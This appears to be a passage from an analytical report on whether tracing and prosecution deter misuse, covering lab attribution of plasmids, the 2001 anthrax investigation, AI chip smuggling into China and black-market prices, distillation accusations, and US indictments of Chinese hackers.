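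In a 2020 public competition to identify which laboratory had designed a plasmid, the best entry ranked the right laboratory first about 82 percent of the time, from more than 1,300 candidates. It ranked the right one in its top ten about 95 percent of the time. Narrowing the list to ten would save investigators a great deal of work, but an accusation based on the first guess alone would be wrong almost one time in five. The plasmids' designers also had no reason to hide, and all the larger laboratories were already in the reference library, whereas a secret weapons laboratory would not be.

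No such model is publicly known to have identified the maker of a dangerous organism, so nobody can say whether these models deter anyone. The nearest precedent involved bacteria that nobody had engineered. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Scientists found four distinctive mutations in the spores and tested for them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced them to a single flask at an Army laboratory in Maryland.

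Other people had access to spores from that flask, so agents used laboratory records, emails and interviews to settle on one scientist, Bruce Ivins. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Three years later, a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the mailed spores came from.

The investigation took nearly seven years and never led to a trial, so it probably deterred few future attackers. It had a clearer effect on laboratories. In 2010 the White House ordered stricter checks on people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, which could stop another insider even if nobody could trace the spores.

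## Whether tracing and prosecution have reduced smuggling and copying

American prosecutors have brought more chip-smuggling cases since 2025, but the number of cases is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling. For example, if smugglers sent 100 shipments one year and 60 the next, but agents searched harder and detected 18 instead of 10, cases would rise even though smuggling had fallen. Case counts also leave out deals that brokers turned down for fear of arrest.

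Rule changes also make it harder to tell whether tracing and prosecution have reduced smuggling, because they alter how much anyone can gain by it. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It lifted the restriction in July, and black-market demand then appeared to fall, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Buyers who could expect a legal supply had less need of smugglers, regardless of how well chips were traced.

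### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimates. CNAS (2023) guessed in October that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

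The range is so wide because the method multiplies two uncertain numbers. Epoch AI, which adopted the method, assumed that 38 to 150 vendors were selling smuggled chips in 2024 and that each sold 204 to 12,000 a year. Multiplying the low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's own median estimate of smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI averaged two calculations. The first starts with 12 alleged cases of diversion, discounts them because some claims may be false, and scales up the result to include undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by sales per vendor, as CNAS did, and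 gives 700,000.

The first calculation depends heavily on the allegations about Super Micro's servers and Megaspeed, which account for nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list. No court has confirmed the quantity in either case, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

The estimate also assumes that about 25 percent of diverted computing power has been discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. That assumption comes from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the estimate can't show how often investigators catch chip smugglers.

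Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a similar total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI reused part of CNAS's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Much of the increase came from smugglers switching to more powerful chips, since the number of chips rose by only about two thirds. The ranges of the two estimates also overlap. More important for deterrence, the figures end three months before the Super Micro indictment, so they can't show how smugglers responded to it.

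C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used shipping records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). Together they were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

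Official trade statistics suggest a far larger flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The 50 shipments were worth less than half a percent of that gap. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because two countries can record the same goods differently, especially if the goods only pass through one of them.

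### Legal purchases and overseas rental

Chinese companies can also buy chips legally, use domestic ones or rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total from all these sources at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Domestic chips and overseas rental provide most of it. Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of that total. Epoch AI puts them at roughly a third of China's computing power, but its estimate covers only chips physically moved into China.

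Legal sales are easier to count, although a licence doesn't guarantee a delivery. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 ban. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the looser rules of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips. But a disagreement between the US and Chinese governments over the conditions held up those sales until at least April, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026).

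The effects of rental are the hardest of these to separate from those of smuggling. If prosecutions frightened a Chinese company into renting servers in Malaysia instead of buying smuggled ones, smuggling would fall but the company would still have the computing power.

### What happened to black-market prices

Prices are available sooner than estimates of volume. The best series is for servers that contain eight of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips.

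| Date | Price quoted in China | Price in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000) | About $500,000 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 |
| September 2026 | $2 million, according to one trader | No figure |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 |

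The first two rows come from Reuters interviews carried by The Standard. The June prices come from a Financial Times investigation, which Diario Financiero published in Spanish as *Los chips de IA de Nvidia prohibidos duplican su precio*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) and The Insider's *WP* report the November prices, which Washington Post journalists collected in Shenzhen.

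In late 2025, a smuggled server cost only slightly more in China than a legal one in the United States, which suggests smugglers had little trouble getting supplies. Reuters' sources said the price rose sharply after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026. Traders told the Financial Times that investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia had also made servers harder to find.

Demand was rising too. Three Chinese developers reported that use of their models in February and March had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Memory chips had also become more expensive, but that can't explain most of the price increase, because it would have raised American prices as well.

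Enforcement probably did reduce the supply of smuggled chips, at least relative to demand, but that doesn't show it deterred anyone. The alleged Super Micro scheme accounts for half the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, and shutting down such a large supplier would raise prices even if every other smuggler carried on as before. Better evidence of deterrence comes from a trader who told the Financial Times that the business was getting riskier for middlemen, though traders have reason to talk about risk when explaining high prices to customers.

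Higher prices also make smuggling more tempting for anyone still willing to do it. A broker who paid the American price in late 2025 and sold at the Chinese one would have made about $70,000 per server before expenses. At the lowest November quote, that margin would be at least $2.4 million. This is such a large increase in the gain G in the expected-penalty formula that a penalty that would have deterred a broker in 2025 may no longer do so.

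The November figures are asking prices, and some buyers may have refused to pay them. According to The Insider, traders show the servers only after buyers prepay. One trader complained that demand becomes very low once prices pass a certain point. The Financial Times also found middlemen who took deposits for servers they couldn't supply.

Enforcement also changed some routes. Buyers could still get H200s, but they usually had to complete the purchase in Hong Kong and arrange informal transport to the mainland. American arrests alone can't explain this change, because much of the inconvenience came from Chinese customs officers, who had orders to keep H200s out to help domestic chipmakers.

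### People who carried on after others were caught

In December 2025, the month American authorities announced the Gatekeeper smuggling case, the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. The real servers had allegedly gone to China already, so the defendants could no longer avoid the crime by stopping, and news of another case might even have made them more anxious to hide it. The episode therefore can't show whether the announcement deterred anyone who had not yet started smuggling.

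Public accusations of distillation had a similar result. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, and the campaign it attributed to Alibaba began in April. If that attribution is right, the naming of three competitors was not enough to deter the campaign's operators. But nobody had imposed a serious penalty on the three companies, so this case doesn't show whether sanctions would deter distillation.

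Moonshot is a more direct test because Anthropic had already publicly accused it. OpenAI linked a core group of operators to the company after suspicious requests in July, five months after that accusation. If both attributions are correct, being named apparently didn't make Moonshot stop, though it might have done less distillation than it otherwise would have. Anthropic's much higher count of exchanges for Alibaba doesn't settle whether naming reduced distillation, because Alibaba is a different company and Anthropic may have become better at finding suspicious accounts.

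### Chinese hacking after 2014

The closest historical test began on May 19, 2014, when the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. This was the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and in September his officials were reportedly considering using them against China. On September 25, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage.

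*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, examined 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries. Active intrusions peaked at just over 70 a month in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 by the beginning of September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the overall fall at 90 percent in two years.

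The fall in Chinese hacking was probably real, at least in the kind FireEye could see. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA also reported a decline. FireEye had little reason to invent one, since it blamed the downturn when it announced plans to lay off about 10 percent of its staff.

Most of the fall came before the 2015 agreement, so the agreement can't have caused it. The timing of the indictment fits better, since FireEye dates the main decline from mid-2014. But the peak was eight months before the indictment, and several other things were changing in China.

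Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private business. The indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired the accused officers' unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted a more modern and less corrupt army. Hackers may also have become stealthier or chosen their targets more carefully, so FireEye noticed fewer of their intrusions.

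These explanations are compatible. An embarrassing indictment might have given Xi another reason to discipline the army, and the threat of sanctions might have made him more willing to sign an agreement. FireEye credits Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure without saying how much each contributed. It had an interest in crediting public exposure, since its subsidiary Mandiant had exposed the officers' unit in 2013.

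Groups reacted differently. One group changed neither its tools nor its infrastructure between mid-2014 and June 2016. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them, and made some of the new ones harder to detect. A third appears to have stopped attacking American organisations but then broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. If all groups had reacted like the third, American figures would have looked like a success even though the harm had moved to other countries.

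*Attribution by Indictment*, a law journal essay, cites a November 2015 Washington Post report that China had moved commercial hacking from the army to a civilian agency after the indictment. If so, the charges influenced who did the hacking more than whether China did it.

### Whether later indictments worked

By 2020, American prosecutors had brought 23 more sets of such charges against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020). After an indictment alleged a 12-year hacking campaign against firms in a dozen American states, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argued in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that such charges had failed as a deterrent.

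Williams made the same case in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*. Indictments had increased considerably since 2017, yet media and government reports suggested that state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished. The defendants in the Equifax case, one of the largest thefts of personal data on record, would almost certainly never appear in an American court. Officials quoted in WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* also said that theft had continued.

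Lawfare describes two camps, and only one thinks the charges lack serious impact. Continued hacking is good evidence that indictments didn't solve the problem, but there might have been even more hacking without them. A better test would compare groups that prosecutors named with similar groups they didn't, before and after each indictment. It would still have to account for prosecutors choosing to name the most active groups, whose activity might have fallen anyway after an unusually busy year.

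The contrast between 2015 and later years fits the theory of deterrence. Before the agreement, Washington was threatening sanctions against Chinese companies that had foreign business to lose, whereas most later indictments were of individuals who could avoid arrest by staying in their own countries. But one period of apparent success is not enough to prove that the threat of sanctions caused it.

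### Licences and other forms of denial

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It is meant to keep chips from reaching smugglers in the first place, rather than to trace them afterwards. Licensing lets officials refuse a suspicious buyer without proving that the buyer has smuggled anything. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

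Data centres must also check who owns their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, this raises a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have until about February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get licences. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The rule therefore relies on punishment as well as denying access, and officials will need evidence to decide whom to punish.

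It is too early to know whether the rule reduces smuggling. Sellers in Shenzhen blamed tighter American controls for the latest price rise, an early sign that they expect fewer chips. But Chinese AI companies rushed to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Exports to those data centres could fall in early 2027 simply because customers ordered early.

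Some older forms of denial have had mixed results. Nvidia refuses to service or repair smuggled servers and calls building data centres with them a dead end, but buyers have apparently been willing to pay twice the American price for them. Chinese customs checks seem to have been more effective against imports of the H200. One trader told the Financial Times that nobody dared to use a certain import method on a large scale, because people could defy American rules but not Chinese ones. Customs officers can stop a shipment at the border, and Chinese police can arrest the smuggler.

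CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved logistics companies, with tags and digital shipping documents to track the goods. This would combine denial with attribution, since the tags would make shipments hard to divert and also help investigators trace them. If smuggling then fell, it would be very hard to tell which effect had contributed more.

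A fall in smuggling in 2027 would raise the same problem. In November 2026, the licence rule took effect, Megaspeed was added to the Entity List, and Nvidia promised to make overseas cloud companies use its tracking software. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that Huawei expects to have its next AI chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Any of these could reduce smuggling, but only some are related to tracing.

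Comparing countries could help, but smugglers can move between them. In an invented example, diverted shipments through Malaysia fall 40 percent after the rule, from 100 to 60, while those through a country it doesn't cover fall 10 percent, from 50 to 45. But if 10 shipments moved from Malaysia to the other country, both would otherwise have seen a fall of 30 percent. Something common to both, such as fear of prosecution or better Chinese chips, would then explain the whole reduction, and the rule would only have changed the route. Researchers would need serial numbers or shipping records to detect such a move.

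### Who responds to the threat

Companies with foreign customers, investors or suppliers appear to respond most to the threat of American sanctions. The threat has had a clearer effect on who owns Nvidia servers than on who uses them. Reuters' sources said many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear sanctions. They still want the computing power, and some buyers priced out of the market have looked into renting B300 servers for as much as 190,000 yuan a month.

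Brokers respond too, partly by charging more for the risk. But the Washington Post found traders in Shenzhen doing business openly, as Chinese law allows. American investigators may be able to cut off these traders' supply, but they have little hope of arresting them.

State-backed institutions seem less worried that Washington will trace them. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, yet the purchases appeared in government records. Beijing has more influence over such buyers, as its customs policy on the H200 suggests.

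Foreign charges probably have the least effect on intelligence services and military hackers, because their own government protects them, but they do have to obey that government. If American pressure contributed to the fall in hacking after 2014, it probably did so by giving Xi a reason to restrain the army rather than by making individual officers fear an American prison.
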